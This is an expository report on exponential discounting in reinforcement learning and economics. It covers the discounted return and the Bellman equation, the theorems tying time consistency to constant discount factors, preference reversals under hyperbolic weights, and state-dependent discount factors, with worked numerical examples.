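# Exponential discounting in reinforcement learning and the time preferences it leaves out

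## What the discount factor does

Exponential discounting is a rule for comparing events that happen at different times. It gives full weight to what happens now and multiplies the weight by the same constant, usually a little below one, for each step of delay. Economists have used the rule since the 1930s to model saving and spending. It is also the standard way to score behaviour in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The rule is simple and mathematically convenient, but it cannot represent every attitude people have to time. Many people discount the near future more steeply than the far future, and some philosophers think welfare matters equally whenever it occurs.

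### The model and the return

In reinforcement learning, a learning program called the agent starts each step in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to another state. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this with a set of states, actions and rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state.

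Take a machine with two states, good and worn. A good machine can run gently, which earns 2 and keeps it good, or run hard, which earns 3 and wears it out. A worn machine earns 1 per step for ever, and nobody can repair it. (All the transition probabilities here are 0 or 1. A more realistic model might give hard running a one-in-ten chance of wearing the machine out.)

To choose between running gently and running hard, the agent needs a single score for a whole stream of rewards. The usual score is the discounted return,

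$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that arrives $t$ steps from now and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The weight as a function of delay, here $d(t) = \gamma^t$, is the discount function. Running gently for ever scores $2/(1-\gamma)$. Running hard once and then living with a worn machine scores $3 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.9 the scores are 20 and 12; with γ = 0.3 they are about 2.9 and 3.4. The best policy flips at γ = 0.5, although the machine is the same in both cases.

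Raising γ can change an agent's choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a forked path on which the agent goes left for very small and very large values of γ and right for those in between. For example, suppose the left branch gives a reward of 4 now and 10 two steps later, and the right branch gives 13 after one step. The agent goes left when γ is below 0.5 or above 0.8.

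The return has a convenient recursive structure. Everything after the first reward is γ times the return counted from the next step, so $G = r_0 + \gamma G'$. If $v(s)$ stands for the best expected return obtainable from state $s$, this gives the Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big\}.$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, under the best available action. In the example with γ = 0.9, the worn machine has value 10, because 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. The good machine has value 20, the larger of 2 + 0.9 × 20 and 3 + 0.9 × 10. An agent that knows these two numbers can choose well by looking one step ahead.

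### Finite sums, convergence and noise

Without discounting, the machine's gentle policy earns 2 + 2 + 2 + … and the hard policy earns 3 + 1 + 1 + …, both without end. Both totals are infinite, so they cannot rank the policies, even though the gentle policy earns twice as much per step in the long run. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) presents the discount factor as one of two classic solutions; the other is to compare average reward per step. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the discounted return cannot exceed $r_{\max}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Tasks that are sure to end don't need discounting to keep the total finite. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) notes that researchers have traditionally set γ = 1 for tasks that come in finite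 episodes.

A finite value still has to be computed, and here γ does something different. The agent can start from any guess about the values, put the guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, take the result as a new guess, and repeat. Write $Bv$ for the result of one such update and $\|v - v'\|$ for the largest gap, over all states, between two sets of guesses. Then for every state $s$,

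$$|(Bv)(s) - (Bv')(s)| \;\le\; \max_a \, \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, |v(s') - v'(s')| \;\le\; \gamma\, \|v - v'\|.$$

The first inequality holds because the rewards cancel and two maxima cannot differ by more than the largest gap between matching entries. The second holds because an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap. Each update therefore shrinks the largest gap between two value estimates to at most γ times its previous size. This makes the update a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating it leads to the same answer from every starting point.

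With γ = 0.9 and a first guess of zero everywhere, the first three updates for the machine's good state give estimates of 3, 4.7 and 6.23, against a true value of 20. The errors are 17, 15.3 and 13.77, each nine tenths of the one before. About 50 updates bring the error below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the same accuracy takes roughly 750. The guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1 and no longer holds at 1. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that basic value iteration (the procedure just described) may not converge without a discount in the update. They also ran a standard learning algorithm with a range of discount factors and found, as expected, that high values slowed convergence and low values produced worse policies.

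Finally, the discount factor reduces noise in the agent's estimates. An agent that learns from experience estimates returns from sampled runs, and a reward far in the future depends on many chance events along the way. As a rough illustration, suppose every reward carries independent noise with variance 1. The variance of the return is then $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about 5 for γ = 0.9, about 50 for γ = 0.99 and about 500 for γ = 0.999. A smaller γ therefore makes the estimates less noisy, but it also biases them if the designer wants good long-run performance, because they largely ignore later rewards.

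*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) is a case study in which a learning agent adjusts another algorithm's settings while that algorithm runs. It treats 0.99 as the default discount factor and reports that larger values make it easier to plan far ahead but make learning less stable. *AdaGamma* (2026), which proposes varying γ, reports that most deep reinforcement learning methods keep it fixed.

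### Three readings of the same number

All of this treats γ as a piece of mathematics. People also give it a meaning, and there are several to choose from.

The discount factor can be read as a risk of termination. If the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does, it is still running $t$ steps from now with probability $\gamma^t$. A reward due then is collected only if the process is still running, so its expected value is $\gamma^t$ times its size. The expected undiscounted total over this random lifetime therefore equals the discounted return exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) traces this observation to Cyrus Derman's 1970 work and infers from it that an endless discounted problem is equivalent to one that ends, with probability one, after finitely many steps.

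The equivalence holds only if the stopping chance is known and constant. If the agent is unsure of the stopping chance, the weights take a different shape, which a later section derives. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a single γ may misdescribe the risk if the stopping chance depends on what the agent does. This would happen if running the machine hard could destroy it.

The discount factor can also be read as an interest rate. If money grows at rate $i$ per step, one unit due next step is worth $1/(1+i)$ now, so a discount factor of γ corresponds to $i = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to interest of about 1.01% per step. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions both this reading and one based on an agent's death.

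The last reading is impatience, where the agent, or whoever designed it, cares less about what comes later just because it comes later. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, distinguish this from the other two readings. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for preferring immediate satisfaction to delayed satisfaction as such.

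The formula is the same in all three cases, but different facts would justify it in each. An engineer can estimate a termination risk from failure records and get an interest rate from market data, but could not use either to show that an agent ought to be impatient. In many environments, none of the three interpretations applies. Dewanto and Gallagher call the discount factor artificial in that case and class it as part of the solution method. Whether it is then a preference at all is discussed near the end of this report.

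### From Samuelson to the textbooks

The form came from economics. Nineteenth-century writers had explained saving by a mixture of motives. According to Frederick and colleagues, John Rae wrote in 1834 about the wish to leave bequests, the capacity for self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasures. In 1937 Paul Samuelson combined all such motives into one number, the discount rate ρ. In modern notation, a person weights her well-being $t$ periods ahead by $(1/(1+\rho))^t$, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1/(1+ρ).

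*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure utility on a scale that captures the size of differences between options as well as their ranking. Observing how someone spreads an income over time offered a way to do this, provided one already knew how that person discounts. He therefore assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity". Towards the end of his article, he discussed the "serious limitations" of the analysis and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind.

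Samuelson added that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". Frederick and colleagues take this as a refusal to endorse the model as a standard for how people should choose. The sentence is a little narrower, since it separates his measured utility from welfare, but it does not seem to recommend discounting. Economists still adopted the model almost at once, both as a description of behaviour and as a norm for public policy. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans strengthened its standing by deriving it from a set of axioms, although according to Frederick and colleagues he did not argue that it was psychologically or normatively plausible either.

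Discounted sums entered the mathematics of control with Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem by working out the value of each state from the values of its successors. Pitis reports that Bellman's 1957 MDP arose from a problem about replacing equipment, similar to the machine example above. Five years later, David Blackwell used the discounted total to deal with infinite sums. Current textbooks keep the formula and much of the reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with γ near zero as short-sighted and names finite returns and the contraction property as the mathematical advantages of discounting. These are practical reasons to discount, and Pitis wrote in 2019 that nobody had established that a fixed discount suits general use, for example as a model of human preferences.

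### How far ahead, and in what units

Similar values of γ can describe very different agents. The sum of all the weights, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is called the effective horizon. Under the termination reading, it is the expected number of steps before the process stops.

| γ | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Effective horizon | Steps that carry 99% of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 10 | 44 |
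| 0.99 | 0.37 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and rewards more than 100 steps away carry about 37% of the total weight. To include at least 99% of the weight, an agent has to look more than four horizons ahead.

These figures can't be interpreted without knowing how long a step is. A factor of 0.99 leaves 37% of the weight after a century if each step is a year, but only about 2.6% after a single year if each step is a day. Similarly, a robot that makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of ten seconds. If an engineer speeds the controller up to a hundred decisions a second and leaves γ alone, the horizon drops to one second, and the robot may start to neglect things it used to plan for. To keep the same discounting per second, the engineer has to raise γ to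 the power of the new step length divided by the old one, which gives $0.99^{0.1}$, or about 0.999. Samuelson's original version avoids this problem because he worked in continuous time with weights $e^{-\pi t}$, where π is a rate per unit of time.

### What the rule demands

An agent that uses the weights $\gamma^t$ has to apply the same weights each time it evaluates future rewards, so a reward ten steps away always gets the weight $\gamma^{10}$. Lattimore and Hutter call such a discount function sliding, because the weights move with the agent. Many other discount functions are also sliding, including hyperbolic discounting, $d(t) = 1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and slowly later.

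The rule also requires one constant factor. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) show that for hyperbolic weights with $k = 1$, one further step of delay multiplies the weight by 1/2 at the start but by 10/11 nine steps out, whereas exponential weights shrink by γ every time. If the factor changes with delay, an agent can abandon its own plans as their dates approach. The next section proves that, among sliding discount functions, only the exponential rules this out. But a constant factor must also be the same in every state, for both the good machine and the worn one, and consistency over time does not require that.

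For tasks that may never end, the discount factor γ must be below 1. Setting γ = 1 would weight all future steps equally, and the machine's two income streams would both add up to infinity again.

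## Why time consistency leads to a constant discount factor

Many people who are offered \$100 in 30 days or \$110 in 31 days choose the \$110. Thirty days later, when the choice is \$100 today or \$110 tomorrow, many of them take the \$100. The amounts and dates are the same both times, and they have learned nothing new in between. This change of ranking, caused only by the passage of time, is called a preference reversal. Lattimore and Hutter introduce the problem of changing plans with this example, which comes from experiments on human choice (a later section covers the evidence).

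Hyperbolic weights produce this reversal. With $d(t) = 1/(1+t)$ and $t$ in days, the \$100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 at the start and the \$110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the agent plans to wait. Thirty days later the \$100 is worth 100 and the \$110 is worth 110/2 = 55, so it prefers the \$100. Its preference switches nine days before the \$100 is due, when both options are worth 10.

Exponential weights cannot produce it. On day $n$, the value of the \$110 divided by the value of the \$100 is

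$$\frac{110\,\gamma^{31-n}}{100\,\gamma^{30-n}} = 1.1\,\gamma,$$

and $n$ has dropped out. An agent with γ above 10/11, or about 0.909, prefers the \$110 on every day up to the thirtieth, and an agent with a lower γ prefers the \$100 on every one of those days.

An agent is time consistent if the plan it judges best now still seems best to it when the later steps come due, provided it has learned nothing unexpected. Exponential discounting has this property and, less obviously, no other sliding discount function does.

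### Strotz's theorem and its proof

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it. His consumer has a fixed stock of goods to spread over time and discounts future satisfaction according to its distance from the present. The best plan makes the discounted benefit of a little more consumption equal at all dates. How consumption should rise or fall around a given date therefore depends on the percentage rate at which the discount function falls at that distance. The distance shrinks as the date approaches, so the old plan stays best only if the rate is the same at every distance, which makes the discount function $k^t$ for some constant $k$. Strotz called this "the harmony case". In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957, so a consumer who divides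 goods between the two years in 1956 has no reason to divide them differently a year later.

Lattimore and Hutter proved a more general result for agents that act in discrete steps, in environments that may involve chance. Let $D(k,t)$ be the weight that an agent uses at time $k$ for a reward that arrives at date $t$. This notation allows the agent to use a completely different set of weights at each time. Their theorem is that the agent is time consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

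$$D(k,t) = \alpha_k\, D(0,t) \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

The weights used at any later time must be a positive multiple of the original weights. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) states the positivity condition explicitly.

One direction of the proof is short. If all the later weights are $\alpha_k$ times the original ones, the value of every plan for the remaining steps is also multiplied by $\alpha_k$. Since $\alpha_k$ is positive, the ranking of plans does not change, and the best plan remains the best.

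For the other direction, assume the agent is consistent and must choose between a reward $r_1$ at date $t_1$ and a reward $r_2$ at a later date $t_2$. The rewards are sized so that the agent is indifferent at time 0, which means $r_1 D(0,t_1) = r_2 D(0,t_2)$. Suppose that at time $k$ the weight on $t_1$ is larger relative to the weight on $t_2$ than it was at time 0. The agent then strictly prefers $r_1$ at time $k$. If $r_1$ is made very slightly smaller, the agent plans at time 0 to wait for $r_2$ but still takes $r_1$ at time $k$, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works in reverse if the relative weight on $t_1$ has fallen. So the ratio between the weights of any two dates must never change. If the ratio is fixed for $t_1$ and $t_2$, and also for $t_2$ and $t_3$, the same multiplier $\alpha_k$ applies to all three dates, and by extension to every date.

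The \$100 example fits this proof. At the start, the hyperbolic weight on day 30 is 32/31, or about 1.03, times the weight on day 31. On day 30, the ratio is 2. If the later sum is between 1.03 and 2 times the earlier one, the agent will plan to wait for the later sum but take the earlier one when day 30 arrives. The example falls in this range because \$110 is 1.1 times \$100.

So far the weights could have any shape. Now add the requirement that the discount function is sliding, so that the weight depends only on the delay and $D(k,t) = d(t-k)$. For $k = 1$ the theorem gives $d(t-1) = \alpha_1 d(t)$, or

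$$d(t) = \frac{1}{\alpha_1}\, d(t-1).$$

Each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same number. If that number is γ and $d(0) = 1$, then $d(t) = \gamma^t$. Conversely, $\gamma^{t-k} = \gamma^{-k}\gamma^t$, so exponential weights satisfy the time-consistency condition with $\alpha_k = \gamma^{-k}$.

Besides consistency, the result requires that the agent value a plan by adding up rewards, each multiplied by a weight that depends only on when the agent evaluates the plan and when the reward arrives. It also requires that the discount function be sliding, meaning that the weight depends only on the delay between those two times. Strotz showed that the satisfaction at a given date may depend on the calendar or on consumption at other times, as long as it does not depend on the date from which the person evaluates it.

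Consistency also has to hold in every environment, and a hyperbolic agent may never face a choice that makes it abandon a plan. Lamont and colleagues simulated an agent that could take a small reward at every step or follow a longer path to a large one. The agent kept to its plans in all but one of the hyperbolic settings they tried. In the remaining setting, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then go after the large one, but it never left for the large one. The parameter values they report would not produce this behaviour under their stated formula, so the simulation illustrates procrastination but cannot show which values cause it.

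### Weights tied to the calendar

Without the sliding premise, many other kinds of discounting are also consistent. In fixed-lifetime discounting, for example, an agent weights all rewards equally up to date $m$ and gives no weight to later ones. This satisfies the theorem because the weight on each date never changes. Its drawback, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, is that someone has to know the lifetime in advance. More generally, a designer can make an agent consistent by choosing any list of weights for calendar dates and having the agent always use it. Apart from rescaling the weights, there is no other way to build a consistent agent of this additive kind.

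Even hyperbolic weights are consistent if they are fixed to calendar dates. Let the weight on day $n$ be $1/(1+n)$, with day 0 fixed. Day 30 then has weight 1/31 and day 31 has weight 1/32, whether the agent is deciding on day 0 or on day 30, so it waits for the \$110 both times. The same curve produced the reversal only because the agent restarted it each day.

Exponential discounting is often called the only consistent kind, but this is true only if the discount function depends on delay alone. Skalse and Abate (2025) make the claim correctly in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, because they include that condition in their definition of a discount function. The condition may be too strict as a description of people. Lattimore and Hutter argue in *General Time Consistent Discounting* that many agents, humans in particular,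 are best modelled with discount functions that change with age. A changing discount function can be consistent, but only if the relative weights of the dates still to come stay fixed.

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, separate the same two ingredients in a form that is easy to check. They call a discount function multiplicative if

$$D(s,t) = D(s,u)\,D(u,t) \quad \text{whenever } s \le u \le t,$$

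so that discounting a reward from $t$ back to $u$, and then from $u$ back to $s$, gives the same answer as discounting it in one go. They call it time-homogeneous if $D(s,t) = D(s+h,\,t+h)$, which is the sliding premise under another name. Multiplicativity is time consistency, for positive weights scaled so that an immediate reward has weight 1. To see this, put $t = k$ in Lattimore and Hutter's condition. It gives $\alpha_k = 1/D(0,k)$, and therefore $D(0,t) = D(0,k)\,D(k,t)$.

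Sliding hyperbolic weights are homogeneous but fail the multiplicative test. With $d(t) = 1/(1+t)$, a reward two steps away has weight 1/3, but discounting it one step at a time gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

If a discount function is multiplicative but not homogeneous, the Bellman equation still holds, but the agent needs a separate value for each state at each date, and its best action may depend on the date. For example, if the operator of the machine from the previous section has a fixed lifetime and does not otherwise discount, the best policy is not stationary. The operator should run the machine gently until the last step and then run it hard, because wearing it out at that point has no later consequences.

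If the discount function is homogeneous but not multiplicative, the Bellman equation fails. The equation requires the agent to act tomorrow to maximise the same quantity that today's calculation assigns to tomorrow, but a hyperbolic agent will then be maximising a different quantity.

### Consistency, stationarity and time invariance

Time consistency is easy to confuse with two related properties. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines all three for choices between dated payments. We can distinguish them by asking someone three questions based on the \$100 example. Today, we ask whether they prefer \$100 now or \$110 tomorrow, and whether they prefer \$100 in 30 days or \$110 in 31. On day 30, we ask whether they prefer \$100 now or \$110 tomorrow.

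Stationarity means that delaying two payments by the same amount doesn't change which one a person prefers today. Time invariance means that the person gives the same answer to "\$100 now or \$110 tomorrow" today and on day 30. Time consistency means that the person makes the same choice between \$100 on day 30 and \$110 on day 31 whether they choose today or on day 30.

| Agent's weights | Today: now or tomorrow | Today: day 30 or day 31 | On day 30: now or tomorrow | What holds |
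|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | \$110 | \$110 | \$110 | All three |
| Hyperbolic, restarted each day | \$100 | \$110 | \$100 | Time invariance |
| Hyperbolic, counted from day 0 | \$100 | \$110 | \$110 | Time consistency |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 today and 0.85 on day 30 | \$110 | \$110 | \$100 | Stationarity |

Halevy proves that any two of the properties imply the third. Each property requires a different pair of the three answers to match, and if two pairs match, all three answers are the same. We therefore have to assume that a person's preferences are time invariant before we can conclude from a reversal between today's two answers that the person will break a plan. Halevy says most of the literature has made this assumption without stating it. In his experiments with students, about half of those who made inconsistent choices had stationary preferences, so their inconsistency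 must have come from preferences that changed between the two dates. Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, find the same confusion in work on group decisions.

Stationarity comes from Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) state it more cleanly in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*. Under stationarity, if two endless programmes of consumption begin with the same item, removing that item from both and moving everything else one period earlier should not change their ranking. This condition applies to one ranking at one moment and does not involve later selves. Koopmans combined it with a form of independence, under which trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what happens afterwards. He derives the discounted sum from his axioms, whereas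 Strotz assumes a weighted sum from the start, as do Lattimore and Hutter.

Stationarity is less appealing than consistency as a rule for rational choice. Strotz gives the example of looking forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. Someone who cares about a particular day can prefer champagne on the 26th to cake on the 27th, but prefer cake to champagne when both are moved a week earlier. This violates stationarity, but the person need never disagree with a later self about what to drink on the birthday. *Time consistency and stationarity* uses a similar example about wine to argue that consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

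### Consistency does not require impatience

The derivation does not require γ to be below 1. If $\alpha_1 = 1$, every date has the same weight, so the relative weights never change. An agent with γ = 1 always chooses to wait for the \$110. In a task that ends, even γ = 1.05, which gives more weight to later rewards, is time-consistent. Strotz recognized that equal weights qualify, and counted a person whose discount function has become constant among the harmony cases. Ko and Huh write the exponential form as $e^{-\delta(t-s)}$ with δ greater than zero, but their two conditions also allow δ = 0.

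Lattimore and Hutter list "no discounting" among their examples and credit the idea to Shane Legg and Hutter. If early rewards matter more, or waiting is risky, the environment's rewards can already reflect this, and the agent can add them up without discounting. This works only if the rewards eventually shrink fast enough to keep the totals finite.

An argument for γ below 1 therefore needs something besides consistency. Koopmans showed that continuity, stationarity and a few other conditions on infinite programmes imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. Bleichrodt and colleagues require every programme to be exactly as good as some constant one, which makes the problem with equal weighting easier to see. With γ = 0.9, a programme that gives one unit of utility now and nothing afterwards is as good as 0.1 per step for ever, since both are worth 1. With equal weights,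 no constant programme matches it. It is better than zero per step for ever, but worse than any positive amount per step for ever, however small, because that amount adds up to infinity.

This is a technical requirement for endless streams, and a person can be consistent without accepting it. It differs in kind from the reason for ruling out hyperbolic discounting, which is time inconsistency. Later sections discuss what equal concern for all times would involve.

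### What inconsistency costs

Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next one, and none to later rewards. In their example, the agent can stop at any step and collect a single reward, or continue and collect nothing at that step. The reward for stopping is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step, the agent plans to continue and stop at the second, because 2/3 is more than 1/2. At the second step, it could get 3/4 by waiting one more step, so it puts off stopping again. It does this at every step and never collects a reward.

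An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 plans to wait until the third step for a reward of 0.75, because the first four rewards, discounted to the start, are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583. At the third step, the agent compares taking 0.75 now with waiting one more step for 0.8, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and stops as planned.

Endless postponement can also occur without inconsistency. An agent with γ = 1 has no best plan in this example, because stopping one step later always earns slightly more. A deadline would remove this problem. The two-step agent, by contrast, has a best plan at every step but fails to carry it out.

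Like the two-step agent, many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter say this rarely seems to cause serious problems in practice, presumably because few games offer rewards that keep improving in this way.

They also prove that slight inconsistency does limited damage. Let $\Delta(j,k)$ be the total difference between the weights an agent uses at times $j$ and $k$, added up over all the dates that are still to come at the later of the two times. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Measured by the weights in use at the start, the agent's loss from changing its mind along the way is at most

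$$\varepsilon + \Delta(0,T) + \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \Delta(k,k+1),$$

where $T$ is the first time at which the rest of the original plan is expected to be worth no more than ε. The sum adds up the small shifts from each step to the next, and $\Delta(0,T)$ covers the overall shift between the start and time $T$. Rounding errors in a computer's exponential weights are therefore harmless. (The 2011 paper omits the proof for reasons of space.)

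We can use the bound to check how far ahead a program needs to look. Suppose the program uses exponential weights but ignores everything more than $H$ steps ahead, which makes it slightly inconsistent. If the weight on calendar date $t$ is written as $\gamma^t$, each step forward changes only one weight, and the whole bound is less than $2\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 50$, this is about 0.1, while the largest possible return is about 10. With $H = 100$, it is about 0.0005. For the agent with the two-step horizon, each step changes a weight from 0 to 1, so the bound grows by 1 per step and soon exceeds anything the agent could have earned.

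Small shifts can still add up over a long time. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case where the weights differ by δ between any two times and the loss is nearly δ per step, so no general bound can be much better.

### Whether later selves should defer

None of this shows that an agent ought to be consistent, but one argument for consistency is that others can exploit an inconsistent agent. Suppose the hyperbolic agent from the beginning owns a claim to \$100 on day 30. A trader offers to exchange it for a claim to \$110 on day 31, for a fee of 20 cents today. The agent accepts because the exchange is worth 21 cents to it. On day 30, the trader offers \$100 immediately in return for the \$110 claim and a \$40 fee. The agent accepts again because \$60 now is worth more to it than \$110 tomorrow. It ends up with \$60 on day 30 instead of \$100, and it has also lost the 20 cents.

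This works only on an agent that does not foresee it. An agent that knew how it would choose on day 30 would turn down the first trade or commit itself in advance. Strotz discussed both kinds of response and saw "nothing patently irrational" in being at odds with oneself over time, provided the person takes the conflict into account. A later section describes how an agent can take it into account.

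Strotz's deeper objection is that the earlier self has no special authority. He describes a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compares them to a family of brothers who share the income from an estate. One brother dies each year, the oldest survivor decides how to divide the income, and each has his own view of how much the others matter. Nobody would call the younger brothers irrational for changing the division when their turn comes. Similarly, the day-0 self who wants \$110 and the day-30 self who wants \$100 disagree, and consistency alone does not settle which is right. Strotz was willing to let people bind their later selves, but only for a period that started a couple of years away, because he trusted a person's judgement more when all the dates were distant than when one was the present.

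This objection works well for the \$100 example, where each option is best from some point of view, but less well for the agent that never stops. At every step, that agent would rather stop at once than never stop, so none of its selves gets what it wants. Similarly, on both day 0 and day 30, the trader's victim would rather have kept the \$100 than end up with \$60 on the same day. In these cases the complaint does not rely on giving the earlier self priority. But it concerns how the selves coordinate, a problem they could solve without sharing the same weights.

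Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that caring properly about the future makes an agent inconsistent. They hold that a forward-looking person should care about their overall well-being in all future periods, which includes how they will then feel about their own future. Suppose, as a simple version of this, that well-being today equals today's pleasure plus $a$ times tomorrow's well-being, $a^2$ times the next day's, and so on. Pleasure in two days then counts twice, once through that day's well-being and once through tomorrow's. The weights on pleasure are 1, $a$, $2a^2$, $4a^3$ and so on. The first day of delay multiplies the weight by $a$ and each later day by $2a$, so the discount factor is not constant and the person will break plans. If tomorrow's well-being were the only future well-being that directly affected today's, the weights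 would be 1, $a$, $a^2$ and so on, and the inconsistency would disappear. Whether a person should also care directly about the day after tomorrow is a question about what to value, and it seems odd to settle it on the grounds that one answer leads to changes of plan.

The case for consistency is stronger for an agent built for a purpose. A designer who wants a machine maintained for ten years has a reason to want the agent to stick to the maintenance plan, whether or not its later selves have any obligation to its earlier ones. That reason applies equally to an agent with γ = 0.9, an agent with γ = 1 and an agent with a fixed lifetime, so it doesn't help the designer choose between them.

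## Discount factors that depend on the state

So far, the weight on a reward could depend only on the date of the evaluation and the date of the reward. Strotz's theorem, that a consistent sliding discount function must be exponential, relies on this restriction. If the weight can also depend on what happens between those dates, an agent can be consistent without applying the same factor at every step.

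In state-dependent discounting, the factor applied at a step depends on the state, the action or the transition. Such a factor can account for the risk of destroying the machine from the first section. Suppose its operator discounts by 0.9 per step, and running the machine hard now has a one in three chance of destroying it, after which it earns nothing. The value of a worn machine is then multiplied by 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 after a hard run, while the future after a gentle run is still discounted by 0.9. Running hard scores 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 9, instead of the earlier 12. The factor of 0.6 applies equally to everything the worn machine might earn later, so it cannot change how the operator ranks plans for that machine.

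### What the axioms allow

Pitis asks what form a rational agent's preferences over long-run behaviour must take. The agent ranks prospects, each a starting state and a policy to follow from there. The ranking must not depend on the date or on how the agent reached the starting state.

Four of the seven axioms are the usual conditions of expected utility theory. The agent never prefers each of two options to the other, and its preferences contain no cycles. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change their order. No prospect is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, decides the choice. Together these conditions give each prospect a utility $U$, and the value of a lottery over prospects is its expected utility. $U$ is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

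The remaining axioms are about planning:

- **Irrelevance of unrealisable actions.** Two policies are equally good from a state if they produce the same behaviour from there, even if they differ in situations that never arise.
- **Dynamic consistency.** Before taking an action, the agent ranks the policies it might follow afterwards in the same order as it will just after taking it.
- **Horizon continuity.** If the agent follows one policy for $n$ steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as $n$ grows.

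The discount factor comes out of dynamic consistency. Fix a state $s$ and an action $a$, and write $a\Pi$ for taking $a$ and then following policy $\Pi$. The agent can score $\Pi$ before acting, by $U(s,a\Pi)$, or after acting, by the expected utility of $\Pi$ from the next state $s'$. The two scores put all policies in the same order, including policies that randomise. Both are expected-utility scales, so they can differ only in their zero and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. There must therefore be a number $R(s,a)$ and a positive number $\Gamma(s,a)$ such that

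$$U(s,a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big].$$

This is the Bellman equation with a variable factor. $\Gamma(s,a)$ converts between the two scales for one action in one state, and the axioms don't require it to be the same for other actions or states. A constant γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but so do many other rules.

### Three paths along a cliff

Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. The cliff has three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. The designer assigns a utility of 50 to staying on the high path forever, 0 to staying on the middle path and 100 to staying on the low path. The designer also assigns utilities to four ways of getting down to the low path.

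| Behaviour | Assigned utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle path, descend at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle path, wait one step, then descend | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, descend at once | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, wait one step, then descend | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |

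The last column uses one reward for each move and a constant γ of 0.9, with the rewards chosen to fit the first five rows. Waiting one step on the middle path lowers the value of a prospect from 80 to 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Staying there forever is then worth −2/0.1 = −20. On the high path, the reward for a step must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and staying forever is worth −30. These values put the middle path above the high path, although the designer ranked the high path higher.

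Changing γ would not help, because the middle path is ahead by $(10 - 10\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for every γ below 1.

The assigned utilities require a different discount factor on each path. On the high path, the utility of waiting one step before descending (60) is halfway from that of never descending (50) to that of descending at once (70), so Γ is 0.5. On the middle path, waiting one step (70) is seven eighths of the way from never descending (0) to descending at once (80), so Γ is 0.875. With rewards of 25 per step on the high path and 0 on the middle path, these factors reproduce all the assigned utilities.

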